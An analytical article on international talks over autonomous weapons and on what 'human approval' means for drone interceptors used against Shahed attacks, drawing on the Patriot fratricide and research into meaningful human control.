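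*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by 3:30. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The headline blames Russia and the United States equally, but the article describes only Russia refusing in those final hours. The United States had helped to weaken the text earlier in the week.

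The decision places no new limits on interceptors, and Russia or the United States can block any binding rule proposed in the CCW over the next two years. Supporters of a treaty could instead try the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty negotiated there might have far more members than one the CCW could agree on, but they probably wouldn't include the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

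### What Ukraine requires of its operators

Ukrainian officials and companies describe human approval differently. SkyFall and Ukrainian commanders insist on confirmation before a lethal strike, and the defence ministry stresses that an operator picks the target for MaXon's interceptor. But Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, says the human is mostly on the loop.

These statements can all be true if one order at the start counts as approval. MaXon's operator gives that order and then supervises. But if approval means confirming through the interceptor's camera that the target is a Shahed, SkyFall's pilot does this and MaXon's operator does not. This stricter standard would be very hard to apply to jets, because when an interceptor meets a Geran-5 head-on, the operator may have only four seconds to confirm the target after the camera detects it.

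These are all descriptions of practice, mostly from people promoting the weapons, so they are weak evidence of what a commander would have to do during a heavy attack. A rule that operators could follow would need to specify when approval happens, what the operator must see first, and what the drone does if the link fails afterwards.

### The case for letting machines choose drones

Governments and manufacturers have a strong argument against requiring human approval for every attack when the target is a Shahed, which has nobody on board and can kill people in an apartment block if it gets through. As an invented example, suppose crews make 500 interception attempts during a raid, and waiting for approval lowers their success rate from 60% to 50%. Fifty more drones would get through. Anyone who wants a person to approve every attack has to count the people those drones kill, as well as the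 friendly drones that approval saves.

According to a machine transcript of a September meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that existing law already applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Turkey argued that human control need not be constant and direct, and that machines should be able to act within parameters a person has authorised, including for self-protection.

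Turkey's point is reasonable for a gun with 12 seconds to fire. Russia's is weaker, because a state free to choose its own definition of control could make almost any weapon meet it. Austria's delegate objected on similar grounds, warning that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

The claim that human approval cannot keep pace holds for missiles close to a ship and for a head-on jet seen only on camera, but not for slow drones on a radar screen. In the earlier example, nine operators taking 30 seconds per drone could approve attacks on 1,000 drones in an hour.

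### The case that control is already empty

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems with automated features. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with little meaningful role in individual attacks, even where a person still presses the button. Operators often do not understand how the system reached its conclusion, lack an independent picture of the situation, and have too little time to question it.

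On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they trusted the classification. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented this, because people did approve the shot.

MaXon's operator has more time than the Patriot crew did, but may not have better information. If the screen shows only a dot with a label, the operator has nothing to check the label against, even with eight minutes to decide. Giving the operator the interceptor's camera picture, or a reliable list of friendly flights, would improve human control more than adding another button.

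Bode and Watts also argue that when armies use a weapon for years and nobody stops them, the way they use it comes to define acceptable human control, whatever diplomats say in Geneva. The Pentagon's exemption gives this some support. In 2012 it covered the defence of crewed ships, vehicles and bases, and by 2023 it also covered uncrewed vehicles. But that is one extension in just over ten years, and the exemption still applies only to weapons that attack equipment under an operator's supervision.

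More recently, Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, followed by a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and record their reasons for refusing a request, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The memo makes requests harder to refuse than to approve, but it does not change the rules on operational use.

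The talks are also moving more slowly than the technology. The CCW has just given itself two years to draw up an instrument, and MaXon took less time than that to go from its founding in early 2025 to shooting down a Shahed by June 2026. But practice has not yet settled the matter, since even activists say that forces have used drones that strike independently only in select instances, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

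### What evidence could settle

The two sides disagree less about shooting down Shaheds than their slogans suggest. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on missiles, and makers such as MaXon say they keep a person's choice in the process. They mainly disagree about whether that choice has any effect, whether weapons meant only for drones will later be used on other targets, and whether other countries should have a legal say in either matter.

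The human mistakes at Fort Hancock and apparently over Kuwait weaken the claim that a person's decision makes an attack safe. They do not show that a machine would have done better, so wrong-target incidents do not settle the first dispute.

A low error rate would not show that an operator is checking the tracks either. Suppose 2% of the tracks on the screen are friendly (another invented number). An operator who approves every track without looking will be right 98% of the time but will reject none of the friendly ones. The number of friendly tracks the operator rejects is therefore the useful figure.

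Armies could measure this in exercises by adding friendly tracks to the screen without telling the operators which ones they are. If operators rejected nine in ten of these tracks, it would be worth waiting for their approval whenever there was time. If they rejected almost none, Bode and Watts would be right about that system, and the army would have to give its operators better information or stop counting their approval as control.
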